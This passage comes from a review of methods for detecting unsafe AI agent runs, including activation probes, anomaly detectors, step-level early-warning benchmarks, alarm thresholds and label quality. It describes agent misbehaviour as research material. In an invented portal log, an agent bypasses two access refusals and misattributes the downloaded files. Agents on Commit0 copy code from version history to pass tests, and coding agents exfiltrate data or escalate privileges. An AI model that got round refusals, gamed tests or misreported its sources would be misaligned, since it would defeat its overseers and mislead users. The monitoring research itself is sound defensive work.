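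They chose the layer by dividing the training data into four parts, then repeatedly fitting probes on three and scoring them on the fourth. For Qwen3-4B, the best choice was to join the last-token and average vectors from layer 22 of 36. The resulting probe has 2 × 2,560 weights and one constant, or 5,121 parameters. Macro-F1 in this validation was 80.9 at layer 22 and 79.0 at the final layer, from which a guard produces its answer, so the middle of the network was slightly more informative.

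One refinement of the probe is an ensemble, which averages the scores of several probes. The other is a multi-layer version, which selects the most informative activations from many layers and fits one classifier to all of them.

### Why activations may reveal more than a verdict

TACIT grew out of a test of whether guards recognise two kinds of risk, harmful content and unsafe tool use. Harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon, is dangerous in itself. Whether tool use is unsafe depends on how the action relates to the tool, the permission for it or the source of the instruction. Step 7 of the invented log is unsafe tool use, because downloading files is harmless unless someone has refused access.

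For unsafe tool use, Jiao and Anderson took 180 pairs of runs from the TraceSafe benchmark. The two runs in each pair have the same messages and actions, and differ only in the description of the tool that the agent calls. In one pair, an agent logs in to Twitter with the user's name and password. The safe description labels and explains both fields, while the unsafe one calls them "u" and "p", so nothing indicates which field is for the password.

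The 258 pairs for harmful content came from another benchmark, HAICOSYSTEM. The two runs in each pair share a scenario and tools, but the agent produces harmful content in only one of them.

A guard's output score is the strength of its "unsafe" answer minus that of its "safe" answer. Rank accuracy is the share of pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe run, in which the unsafe run scores higher. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. All three tested guards, including AgentDoG, had a rank accuracy above 0.7 on harmful content but at or below chance on unsafe tool use.

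They then examined the same models' internal activations. At each layer, they subtracted the safe run's last-token activations from the unsafe run's, averaged the differences over pairs and scaled the result to length one, which gave a direction from safe to unsafe. They scored the runs in held-out pairs by how far their activations lay along this direction. The unsafe run scored higher in up to 94% of the tool-use pairs when they used the guards' activations, and in up to 98% when they used those of general-purpose models. The guards' activations therefore contained information about whether a run was unsafe that their verdicts did not reflect.

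A probe might have learnt only to recognise a badly documented tool anywhere in the text. To check, the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called. In Qwen3-4B, the rank accuracy for separating these runs from the safe ones was 0.54, close to chance, so the probe's direction responded to the tool in use.

The test measures something narrower than "unsafe tool use". The agent takes the same actions in both runs of a pair, and nobody reran it to see whether the poor description caused harm. A direction that detects missing documentation may not detect an agent that ignores a refusal. Ranking two nearly identical runs is also easier than classifying unrelated ones at a fixed threshold.

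The directions for the two kinds of risk were nearly orthogonal through most layers of both general-purpose models, with a cosine close to 0. For directions v and w of length one, the cosine of the angle between them is v · w, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Estimates that were mostly noise could also give a cosine near 0, so Jiao and Anderson split the pairs for each risk into halves and compared the directions estimated from each half. Directions for the same risk agreed well, with cosines of up to 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama.

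The pairs come from two different benchmarks, which might also have made the directions differ. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison within ATBench, after removing the direction that separates unsafe runs in general from safe ones. Classifiers for one risk had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on that risk and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. An AUROC below 0.5 means the classifiers tended to rank unsafe runs of the other kind as safer than safe runs. So a guard that learns mainly from harmful messages can't be expected to recognise unsafe tool use, and its training data needs to cover both.

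### TACIT's scores with all benchmarks in training

Jiao and Anderson combined six benchmarks, trained TACIT on part of the combined data and tested it on the rest. The results below are macro-F1 percentages with Qwen3-4B as the base model.

| Benchmark | AgentDoG | TACIT probe | TACIT multi-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 92.7 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| TraceSafe | 44.7 | 77.5 | 86.5 |
| ATBench | 63.3 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
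| ASSEBench | 81.4 | 85.2 | 89.8 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 43.3 | 67.9 | 72.7 |
| AgentDojo | 48.2 | 65.1 | 76.9 |
| Average | 62.3 | 80.7 | 86.2 |

AgentDoG had the best average of the three open guards, but its comparison with TACIT favours TACIT, which used labelled examples from all six benchmarks, while AgentDoG ran as released. Choosing a better threshold for each benchmark raised AgentDoG's average only to 65.5, so a badly set threshold explains little of the gap between AgentDoG and TACIT.

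Training data explains much more of TACIT's lead. When Jiao and Anderson fine-tuned all of Qwen3-4B on the same data as TACIT, the fine-tuned model averaged 84.2, better than the simple probe and only 2 points below the multi-layer version. TACIT's lead also shrinks to a few points when a benchmark is left out of training. The pooled scores are therefore better evidence that probes are quick to train than that they are much more accurate. The simple probe took 0.36 hours to train, compared with 2.11 hours for fine-tuning.

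### Methods that need no unsafe examples

All the trained detectors described so far need examples of unsafe runs, which are scarce in practice. One-class anomaly detection avoids this by learning from safe data alone. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) defines the task as scoring how typical a new input is of that data. A Markov-chain detector bases this score on the probability that one kind of step follows another.

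*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained a small network on 5,752 normal runs. The network compresses a run's steps into 128 numbers and tries to rebuild the sequence from them, which should be less accurate for unusual sequences. It also learns whether a plan fits its task. On test runs where GPT-5 had inserted wrong steps, precision was 94% and recall was 91%. Standard anomaly detectors did much worse, partly because they averaged the steps together, which diluted the odd ones.

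Some of these errors are obvious, such as closing a music app halfway through a music request. Advani also tested the network on two outside datasets and found recall of 86% and 92%, but those datasets contained no normal runs, so the false positive rate on them is unknown. F1 was 0.96 for runs of two to five steps and 0.87 for runs of more than ten. Advani used artificial anomalies to choose the threshold, so the claim to need no bad examples does not hold for that step. *TrajAD* (2026) goes further and trains on altered runs.

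TraceAegis needs less information from the log, using only each tool's input and output and the order of the calls. A gateway between the agent and its tools can record these without access to prompts or reasoning. TraceAegis learns from normal runs which tools usually come before others and when each makes sense. For example, a clinic agent breaks the usual order if it recommends a department before looking up the symptoms. If it sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat department, the order is familiar but the referral doesn't make sense.

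Liu and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.93 for healthcare and 0.96 for company purchasing, which both have fairly regular workflows. An agent with open-ended research tasks would often do something new and harmless, and a detector based on normal behaviour would probably flag it. Such a detector might also miss step 7 of the invented log, because downloading figures fits the task well.

Hodoscope leaves the judgement to people and helps them decide what to read. It compares groups of runs, such as those of different models on the same tasks. A language model summarises each action in general terms, so that searching for a function in two different programs yields nearly the same summary. Hodoscope converts the summaries to vectors and places them on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together. For group g and point p on the map, it calculates

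Δ(p) = density of group g at p − average density of the other groups at p.

A high Δ marks behaviour that is common in one group and rare in the others. Hodoscope chooses the next action for the reviewer by multiplying a weight based on Δ by the distance to the nearest action already chosen, so the reviewer doesn't keep reading the same behaviour.

Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would read up to and including the first confirmed case of misbehaviour.

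| Test set | Hodoscope | Without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 29 |

On ImpossibleBench, about 1.1% of the actions were misbehaviour, so finding one by reading at random should take about 91 actions (1/0.011). Comparing groups made the most difference on this benchmark and no difference on Commit0. The Commit0 finding was also new. Agents had been copying original code from the version history, and after the maintainers closed this loophole, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

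Hodoscope does not raise alarms for individual runs, and an unusual action may be harmless. If misbehaviour is equally common in every group, the comparison will not highlight it. A single bad run may not form a visible cluster, so Hodoscope might have missed the Medicare breach.

### Cost, access and missing fields

| Design | What it needs | Measured cost | Test with missing fields |
|---|---|---|---|
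| Rule checks | The fields that each rule names | Usually very low | None |
| General model as judge | The log as text and a capable model | 557 to 735 ms per run | GPT-5.4's recall roughly halved without the agent's commentary |
| AgentDoG | The complete run | 53 ms per run | None |
| TACIT | The run and a model with readable activations | 40 ms per run | None |
| Trajectory Guard | The task and the steps | 32 ms per run | None |
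| Hodoscope | Many runs in at least two groups | Under 10 minutes of review per discovery | Indirect: random halves of the actions |

Only the AgentDoG and TACIT times come from the same runs. Advani measured the judges' times with older models and short plans, so a current model reading a long log could take much longer. Operators can limit the total time with layered review, in which a fast detector selects the runs that a slower one reads.

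A probe needs access to a model's activations, but that model doesn't have to be the agent's own. TACIT passes the log through a separate open model, and it worked on runs from closed models such as GPT-4o. An operator can therefore use it without help from the agent's developer, but not through an ordinary chat interface, which returns only text.

There is little evidence on how missing fields affect detectors. The small text classifier described earlier missed most cases without the agent's commentary, which shows the danger of relying on one part of the log. AgentDoG might have a similar weakness, because its quality checks discarded training runs with missing or duplicated steps. The Hodoscope experiment used random halves to measure variation, and any example of a repeated behaviour counted as a hit, so it doesn't show what happens when a log lacks the one refusal that makes a later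 step a breach.

TACIT reads at most 16,384 tokens and cuts the middle out of longer runs, so it can create a gap in a complete log. Many of the unsafe runs in its training data also have tool descriptions that lack details. If an operator's log omits those descriptions to save space or protect private information, TACIT might treat the omission as a sign of danger and give harmless runs high scores.

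## Scoring an unfinished run and deciding when to raise the alarm

Most of the scores in the previous section came from finished runs. For early warning, the detector has to score an unfinished run, and the operator has to decide how high the score must be before someone steps in.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for predicting, from the first steps of a run, whether the run will end in an unethical action. In a run of T steps whose first openly unethical action comes at step k†, the model reads only the first k steps, where k < k†. It answers yes or no, or rates the likelihood from 0 (certainly ethical) to 5 (certainly unethical).

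In the invented portal log, the breach comes at step 7, so the model would read steps 1 to 6 at most. By then the agent has been refused twice. Many agents would stop there and tell the user what they couldn't find, so even a perfect detector could give only a probability of a breach.

A detector might estimate the chance that a run will ever become unsafe, that it will do so within a few steps, or that the action the agent has just proposed would cause harm. The right response to a given probability depends on which of these it estimates. A 30% chance of harm at some point in the next 200 steps might justify a note to a reviewer, but a 30% chance that the next action will cause harm probably justifies a pause.

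### Labelling the step where a run goes wrong

To train or test such a detector, developers need to know when each unsafe run became unsafe, but most benchmarks label only the whole run. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) define the first hazard step as the earliest step whose proposed action would cause concrete harm if the agent carried it out. They converted four benchmarks to a common step-by-step format. A language model proposed a label for each step, following rules written for each benchmark, and two people independently reviewed the labels.

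One of their examples is an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each operation looks routine, but the link exposes the file, so creating it is the first hazard step. In the portal log, the first hazard step is less clear. Step 7 is the obvious choice, but a reviewer who imagines the request at step 6 succeeding might choose step 6, which would shorten every measured lead time by one step.

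*StepSafe* (2026) labels an intervention window for each step as well as the type of violation, because existing datasets do not show when intervention becomes justified. A window suits the portal log, where an operator could reasonably intervene from the second refusal onwards. GPT-5.6 Luna generated these labels, so they reflect that model's judgements about when intervention is justified.

### Measuring whether an alarm came in time

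In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) built 9,429 artificial runs of coding agents from 127 incident patterns. Each rogue run is paired with a clean run of the same task, and a label marks the step where the agent departs from what it was authorised to do. Annotators agreed fairly well on that step, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

Let r be the step where a run turns rogue and d the step of the first alarm. The benchmark has three measures of timing:

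- The early intervention rate is the share of detected rogue runs with r ≤ d ≤ r + 3.
- The intervention gap is the average of d − r over detected rogue runs, so a negative gap means that alarms tend to come before the violation.
- Tokens saved is the share of the text from step r onwards that comes at or after the alarm, averaged over runs where the alarm did not come before r.

The early intervention rate excludes runs that the detector missed, so the last column below shows that rate multiplied by recall. The results are for 108 rogue and 108 clean runs built from incident patterns that the researchers had kept out of development.

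| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Early intervention rate | Intervention gap | Rogue runs flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 | 85% |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 | 20% |
| 23 kinds of policy constraint | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 | 2% |
| Text patterns, then judge | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 | 30% |

The text patterns catch most rogue runs, but their early intervention rate is slightly below the 0.24 that an alarm at a random step would achieve. They also flag 78% of the clean runs, because most of their matches are to ordinary code. The judge's rate was highest on destructive actions, at 1.00, and lower on data exfiltration (0.78) and privilege escalation (0.72). Those two categories are the closest to the portal case, but each had only about 18 rogue runs.

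This measure gives no credit for an alarm before the violation. That is fair for these data, because if twin runs are identical until the violation, an early alarm can only be right by luck. But it also means that StepShield cannot test whether a detector can predict a violation from warning signs, since a detector that did so would score zero.

The measure also counts some late alarms as early. In the portal log, an alarm at step 8 would qualify even though the agent already had the files. This matters less for the judge, which checked each action before it ran and had a median gap of zero.

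Lin and colleagues instead measure lead time, reporting the share of unsafe runs in which the first alarm comes strictly before the first hazard step and the average number of steps between the two. A guard that raised an alarm at step 1 of every run would score very well on both measures, so they mean little without a false positive rate. In their tests on data from SafetyDrift, the guard GuardAgent gave advance warning in 87% of unsafe runs, by 3.07 steps on average, but it also flagged two-thirds of the safe ones.

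### Predicting a violation from risk states

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) predicts violations from a short summary of what the agent has done so far: the most sensitive data it has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two can only go up. Twelve rules, applied in order, convert the summary into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, an agent that has read credentials is at "elevated", and moves to "violated" if it then makes an irreversible network request.

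The next stage is to count how often runs move from one level to another. Suppose a simpler version has three states, with invented counts. Of 1,000 past steps that began in Safe, 800 stayed there and 200 moved to Risky. Of 1,000 that began in Risky, 900 stayed there and 100 moved to Violated. Dividing each count by 1,000 gives the transition probabilities.

| From | To Safe | To Risky | To Violated |
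|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Risky | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. Violated is an absorbing state, meaning that a run cannot leave it, just as an agent cannot unsend an email. To look further ahead, we apply the table repeatedly. For a run that starts in Safe:

| After | Safe | Risky | Violated |
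|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 2 steps | 0.640 | 0.340 | 0.020 |
| 3 steps | 0.512 | 0.434 | 0.054 |
| 4 steps | 0.410 | 0.493 | 0.097 |
| 5 steps | 0.328 | 0.526 | 0.147 |

The chance of a violation within five steps is about 15% from Safe. From Risky it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. An operator who sets the threshold at 40% would get an alarm as soon as a run enters Risky, on average ten steps before the violation. If P is the transition matrix, the chance of a violation within h steps from state i is the entry of Pʰ in row i and the Violated column.

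Over an unlimited number of steps, the chance of a violation in this example is 100% from every state. SafetyDrift has the same property, and Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that every agent left unsupervised indefinitely will eventually commit a violation. This follows from the model having no state for a run that finishes harmlessly. They acknowledge that real agents complete their tasks and stop, so they use the five-step probability.

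Their data come from 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks in four categories. With all categories combined, the five-step chance of a violation is 46% from "mild" but only 30% from "critical". One reason is that "mild" states are especially common in communication tasks, which always ended in a violation. The researchers therefore fitted a separate chain for each category. In communication tasks, the five-step chance is 85% from "mild" and 97% from "elevated". In data handling it is between 56% and 67% from every state, and in system administration and debugging it stays below 5%.

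The resulting monitor updates the risk level at each step, looks up the probability for the task's category and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. On 38 violating and 34 safe test runs, it detected 94.7% of violations (95% confidence interval 83% to 99%) with a false positive rate of 11.8% (5% to 27%). The intervals are wide because there were so few runs. On average, the alarms came 3.7 steps before the violation.

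### The same result from the task category alone

The monitor knows each task's category, and categories differ enormously in how often runs end in a violation.

| Category | Runs | Violations | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 86 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 65 |
| Total | 357 | 186 | 171 |

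A rule that flagged every run in the top two categories would catch 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) before the agent took its first step, with false alarms on 20 of 171 safe runs (11.7%).

We can also estimate how the rule would do on the test set, which Dhodapkar and Pishori drew in proportion from each category and outcome. One-fifth of the runs in the top two categories is 36 violations and 4 safe runs. Flagging them all would catch 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and raise false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%), the same rates as the monitor.

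This may be because, with the fitted probabilities and a threshold of 50%, the monitor would flag every data-handling run, whatever its state, and no technical runs. If its four false alarms were the four safe data-handling runs, it did not separate safe from unsafe runs in that category. A version that also remembered the previous state had the same detection and false positive rates, as we would expect if the monitor's flags depended mostly on the category.

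Dhodapkar and Pishori compared their monitor with no monitor, a keyword rule and two versions of Claude Haiku as a judge. The better Haiku judge detected 57.9% of violations with 47.1% false positives. None of these baselines used past violation rates by category, so beating them does not show that using the agent's behaviour improved the monitor's predictions. A better test would check whether the monitor ranks violating runs above safe ones within the data-handling category.

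The labels may have widened the differences between categories. The labelling system recorded that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but it did not check the email's contents. Dhodapkar and Pishori note that some "violations" may involve agents that had properly removed the sensitive parts. Communication tasks often require the agent to send something, so the monitor may partly be predicting that the agent will complete its task.

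Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard, a small neural network, on the same collection of runs. It gave advance warning in 96.3% of unsafe test runs, an average of 3.63 steps ahead, with a false positive rate of 3.7%. That rate is consistent with one false alarm in 27 safe runs. The category rule would produce about three in the same number, so DreamGuard may be better, but a difference of two runs is weak evidence. DreamGuard's percentages are also consistent with a test set of 27 unsafe runs, while those of several other guards are consistent with 31, so the comparison with them is uncertain too.

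### Learning early risk from whole-run labels

Step labels are expensive, and in some runs the risk builds up without one decisive step. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector using only whole-run labels. It is not a version of the TRACE guard described earlier. An open model such as Qwen3-4B reads each step. A small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, then uses the model's activations to update an estimate of the chance that the run will prove unsafe.

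The difficulty is in choosing a target score for the early part of an unsafe run. Safe and unsafe runs often begin alike, so copying the label "unsafe" to every prefix would teach the network that an innocent first search is dangerous. TRACES trains every prefix of a safe run towards 0. It trains the prefixes of an unsafe run towards 1, but gives step t of a run with T steps the weight

w = ((t/T − ρ) / (1 − ρ))^γ,

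or zero if t/T is below ρ. With ρ = 0.2 and γ = 1, the first two steps of a ten-step run have no weight, step 6 has half weight and step 10 has full weight. A further penalty applies when a later prefix of an unsafe run does not score higher than an earlier one by a set margin.

Li and colleagues calculated AUROC after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of each run and averaged the four values. On ATBench, TRACES with Qwen3-4B averaged 0.82, while the best alternative, a version of AgentDoG, averaged 0.63. But good ranking does not guarantee timely alarms, and at its chosen threshold the same version of TRACES flagged only 47.5% of unsafe runs before their last step. Some of those alarms may also have come after the harm, because without step labels any alarm before the last step counts as early.

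In another test, every prefix inherited the run's label. With Llama-3.1-8B as the reading model, the share of unsafe runs flagged early rose from 41% to 87%, but the precision of early alarms fell from 76% to 57%. Most of the apparent gain came from raising more alarms, as 57% is not far above the roughly 50% precision that flagging every run would give, since about half of ATBench's runs are unsafe.

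Step labels allow a more specific target. DreamGuard sets the target to 1 at the hazard step and the step before it. For each earlier step, the target is multiplied by e^(−1/ρ), where the constant ρ controls the speed of decay. With ρ = 2, the target is 0.61 two steps before the hazard and 0.37 three steps before. Steps further back than a fixed limit have a target of zero.

Lin and colleagues trained TRACES and DreamGuard on SafetyDrift data and compared them on ASSE-Security. TRACES gave advance warning in 48% of unsafe runs and DreamGuard in 35%, but TRACES also flagged 36% of safe runs, compared with 10% for DreamGuard. DreamGuard's average lead time was only 0.61 steps. Many of the benchmark's hazards are immediate, so the earlier steps may offer little warning.

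### Training a guard to forecast

A detector can also write down what it expects to happen and then judge that forecast. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard called Vanguard to do this, using 75,180 prefixes of simulated runs. Each prefix comes with a summary of what happened next and a label of safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, both written by GPT-5.5.

During training, the guard writes several forecasts for the same prefix, then several verdicts based on each forecast. A verdict earns a reward for the correct label and format. A forecast earns

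reward = (1 − λ) × similarity to the real continuation + λ × average reward of its verdicts.

The best setting was λ = 0.5. With it, a forecast with a similarity of 0.8 and an average verdict of 0.5 scores 0.65, while one with a similarity of 0.6 and an average verdict of 0.9 scores 0.75. Training therefore favours forecasts that capture what matters for safety, even if they get other details wrong.

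Xiong and colleagues measured how often attacks on an agent succeeded across four benchmarks. The average success rate was 7.1% with Vanguard, 23.0% with six other defences and 39.7% with no defence. With Vanguard, the agent completed 68% of harmless tasks in AgentDojo, the same as without a guard.

The researchers tested how much the forecasts contributed on three of the benchmarks by removing parts of the method. The attack success rate was 7.2% with the full method, 12.3% when the trained guard gave verdicts without first writing a forecast, and 14.8% when forecasting was left out of training. Replacing the forecast with what actually happened next lowered the rate to 5.2%, so even perfect forecasts would have prevented only a few more attacks.

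Vanguard was much less effective when it was given only the start of a run. On the same three benchmarks, the attack success rate was 28% with the first quarter of the run, 17% with half, 12% with three-quarters and 7% with the whole run. The first quarter was particularly uninformative on LPS-Bench, which tests long-term planning, because evidence of a bad plan often appears later.

*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) found the same pattern in conversations. Its detector, Recast, scored matched pairs of harmful and harmless conversations at equal distances from the violation. The average gap between their scores grew from 0.15 at the greatest distance to 0.69 at the shortest. At the greatest distance, the harmful conversations averaged 0.21, so a threshold low enough to flag most of them would also have flagged many harmless ones.

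These results probably apply more to attacks than to an agent that exceeds its authority unprompted. A malicious instruction in a web page is visible before the agent acts on it. In the portal log, no one attacks the agent, and the only warning signs are two refusals.

### The price of checking at every step

A detector that scores every step has many chances to be wrong. If each step of a harmless run has a probability f of causing a false alarm, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

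1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 0.1%, the result depends heavily on the length of the run.

| Steps in the run | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

To keep the false positive rate at 1% for 200-step runs, the operator would need to limit false alarms to about one per 20,000 steps.

Steps in real runs are not independent. A harmless but unusual task might trigger the detector repeatedly, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer runs. Without independence, we can only say that the chance of at least one false alarm in the 200-step run is between 0.1% and 20%.

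Benchmark runs are short, which hides much of this problem. StepShield's runs average 12.7 steps, and the GPT-4.1-mini judge flagged 5.6% of the clean ones. If its errors were independent and equally likely at each step, it would flag about 60% of clean 200-step runs. Published false positive rates should therefore be reported with the run length.

Frequent checks also take time. In Lin and colleagues' tests on SafetyDrift data, GuardAgent took 6.7 seconds per call and DreamGuard took 0.027 seconds. At one call per step, a 200-step run would need about 22 minutes of checking with GuardAgent and about five seconds with DreamGuard.

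One solution is to set the threshold by run instead of by step. Lin and colleagues record the highest score in each of a set of safe runs and sort these maxima from lowest to highest. For n safe runs and a target false positive rate of α, the threshold is the maximum in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5%, it is the 95th lowest. A new safe run of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of ever crossing the threshold, whether or not its steps are independent.

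The threshold is reliable only if the safe runs used to set it are of the same kind as the runs being monitored. Longer runs have more chances to reach a high score, so a threshold from ten-step runs will be too low for 200-step ones. DreamGuard's thresholds came from SafetyDrift data, and on the three other benchmarks its false positive rate was between 9.8% and 29.4%. Strict targets for the false alarm rate also require many safe runs. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of scores.

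### Letting evidence build up

A high threshold for single steps misses runs in which several weak signs add up. Combining the evidence across steps avoids this. Suppose that 2% of runs like the portal run are concerning (odds of 1 to 49), and that a first refusal is three times as common in concerning runs as in harmless ones, a second refusal five times as common, and a proposal to reach the refused files by another route 20 times as common. If these signs are independent among concerning runs and among harmless runs, we can multiply the starting odds by 3, 5 and 20.

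| Evidence so far | Odds that the run is concerning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| First refusal (step 3) | 3 to 49 | 6% |
| Second refusal (step 6) | 15 to 49 | 23% |
| Proposal to use another route (step 7) | 300 to 49 | 86% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how an alarm can be justified when no single refusal would justify it. The method has a weakness in long runs because each harmless step lowers the odds. If an agent behaves well for 100 steps and then changes course, the odds will already be very low, so it will take more evidence to raise the alarm.

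DreamGuard avoids this by gradually forgetting old scores. At each step it updates a moving average:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × current score.

With β = 0.8, a starting average of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.3, a single score of 0.9 raises the average only to 0.26, so one odd step causes no alarm. A series of scores of 0.5 raises it to 0.18, 0.24, 0.30 (just under the threshold) and 0.34, which triggers an alarm at the fourth step. Averaging protects against isolated errors but delays this alarm by three steps.

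That delay would be dangerous if the agent were about to delete a database. DreamGuard therefore scores the immediate hazard of the proposed action separately, and can block the action on that score regardless of the average. It can also put the run on hold based on a combined score, which also includes a plain average over the most recent steps.

On ASSE-Security, where most hazards are immediate, removing the accumulation across steps reduced recall from 77% to 70% and left the false positive rate and the share of early warnings almost unchanged. Removing the immediate-hazard score, which flags a dangerous action when the agent proposes it, reduced recall much further, to 38%.

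### When waiting costs too much

Waiting for another step gives the detector more evidence, but harm may happen in the meantime. Let q be the probability that the run will become unsafe, and h the probability that an unsafe run does its harm before the next check. A false alarm costs C and the harm costs H. Assume that an alarm now would prevent the harm, and that the next check would settle whether the run is unsafe. Then raising the alarm now has an expected cost of (1 − q)C, and waiting has an expected cost of qhH. The operator should raise the alarm now if

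qhH > (1 − q)C.

In the example above, q is 23% after step 6 of the portal log. If the harm is ten times as bad as a false alarm, waiting is better as long as h is below about 33%. If the harm is 100 times as bad, that limit falls to about 3%. The same evidence can therefore justify an alarm for an agent with access to patient records but not for one that edits a draft.

The value of h should also account for the time needed to respond. If the agent completes five steps in the time a person takes to open the log, an alarm has to come at least five steps before the harm. SafetyDrift's five-step probability is an estimate of qh for a response of that length, so an operator could compare it directly with the costs. If the response time were different, the number of steps covered by the probability would have to change to match.

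For an automatic gate that checks each action before it runs, h can be close to zero. If the gate reliably detects the harmful action, it can block that action when the agent proposes it, so lead time has little value. Early warning is more useful when a person has to decide, or when the harmful action looks harmless by itself.

How much harm a false alarm does also depends on the response. Dhodapkar and Pishori list two responses milder than blocking or pausing: putting a warning in the agent's context and suggesting a safer alternative. An operator can set a low threshold for a warning and a much higher one for ending the run.

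Stricter guards interfere with useful work. When Xiong and colleagues raised λ from 0.5 to 0.75, the average attack success rate across three benchmarks fell from 7.2% to 3.4%, but the share of AgentDojo's harmless tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 68% to 46%. Whether the stricter setting is worthwhile depends on C and H, which can't be determined from a benchmark.

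## Where the labels come from and how their errors are handled

To train or test any of these detectors, someone has to decide which runs were unsafe, and some of those decisions will be wrong. When unsafe runs are rare, an error rate of a few per cent can spoil a training set and make a good detector score poorly in testing.

### Who or what assigns the label

Programmatic checks apply rules like those of a rule-based detector to the log or to the environment's final state, for instance to check whether a restricted file now has an outside recipient. They need few resources and are repeatable, but they miss the same cases as such a detector. In SafetyDrift, rules labelled 85% of the steps and a language model labelled the rest. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the rules, which ignore the contents of emails, also rate some harmless commands too severely. Rules can also be too narrow.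 *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automatic verdicts with those of experts on more than 1,300 web runs and found that rule-based checks rejected many successful runs, although it tested task success, not safety.

A check may also measure something slightly different from what its name suggests. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents a calculator that occasionally returned a wrong number. The most common mismatch occurred when an agent replaced the wrong number without calling the calculator again. The error went no further, but a check that required a second call recorded no verification.

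People can take context into account, but they often disagree. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same safe or unsafe label to 128 of 160 runs (80%). In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators agreed on 210 of 216 runs (97%). The LPS-Bench annotators probably agreed more partly because they had a written safety criterion for each case, while the ForesightSafety-SAGE annotators had to judge whether the agent had respected the stated boundaries over a whole interaction.

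Agreement also falls when the question is more detailed. *ATBench* (2026) had three graduate students classify 50 unsafe runs. Their answers matched the final labels about 85% of the time for the source of the risk and for the harm, but only 60% to 72% of the time for the type of failure. AgentDoG's low score on failure types therefore partly reflects overlap between the categories.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used three annotators, who voted independently to accept or reject each of 1,147 synthetic runs. All three accepted 685 runs and all three rejected 131. Only unanimously accepted runs could enter the dataset, which makes its labels more reliable but leaves out the 331 disputed runs, 29% of the total. Those were probably the harder ones, so a detector will likely do better on HINTBench than on an operator's own logs. The annotators were voting on whether to keep each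 run, so their agreement is only indirect evidence of how well people agree on "safe" and "unsafe".

It is cheaper to have language models label first and people review the results. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), two models decide whether an agent should carry out each proposed action, ask the user first or refuse. The researchers settled cases where the models disagreed and also checked the entire test set, with 92% human agreement. But nobody reviewed actions in the training data that both models mislabelled in the same way. Such mistakes may be common, because models get even clear cases wrong. In ForesightSafety-SAGE, GPT-5.4 contradicted the human label in 19 of the 128 runs on which both human labellers agreed (15%). In LPS-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 did so in 8 of 210 such runs (4%).

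Developers who generate synthetic runs can fix the label in advance. *AgentDrift* (2026) contains 12,536 such runs, many with malicious instructions hidden in tool output, and labels each of their 71,024 steps. The typical error is that a generated run does not contain what its label says it does. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a detector on these runs, whose labels were an estimated 99.6% correct after a manual audit. They then read all 12 attacks that the detector had missed and found that in nine, the step where the attack supposedly entered contained no legible instruction. If those nine labels are wrong, the detector's recall was 99.6%, not 98.5%. The researchers did not reread the runs where the detector's output matched the label, and these may contain similar errors.

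Incident reviews start from real events, and an investigator usually has more evidence than an annotator. HINTBench includes 60 cases, half of them risky, reconstructed from patterns in a company's audits of its office agents. The main problem is that reviews cover only incidents someone noticed. This problem is worse for user reports because users often see only the final answer. In the invented portal log, for example, the user receives a complete table credited to public reports and has no reason to complain.

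### How labels change with the evidence

In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) measured how much a label depends on the evidence behind it. Their benchmark has more than 2,500 runs, with an average of 14.7 turns each. To label a run, they first apply programmatic checks to the tool calls, permissions and changes in the environment. Language models then answer narrow questions that the checks could not settle. If the models disagree or have low confidence, a person decides. They compared the labels from simpler versions of this process with the final labels.

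| Evidence used | Agreement with the final label | Unsafe runs missed | Needless refusals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
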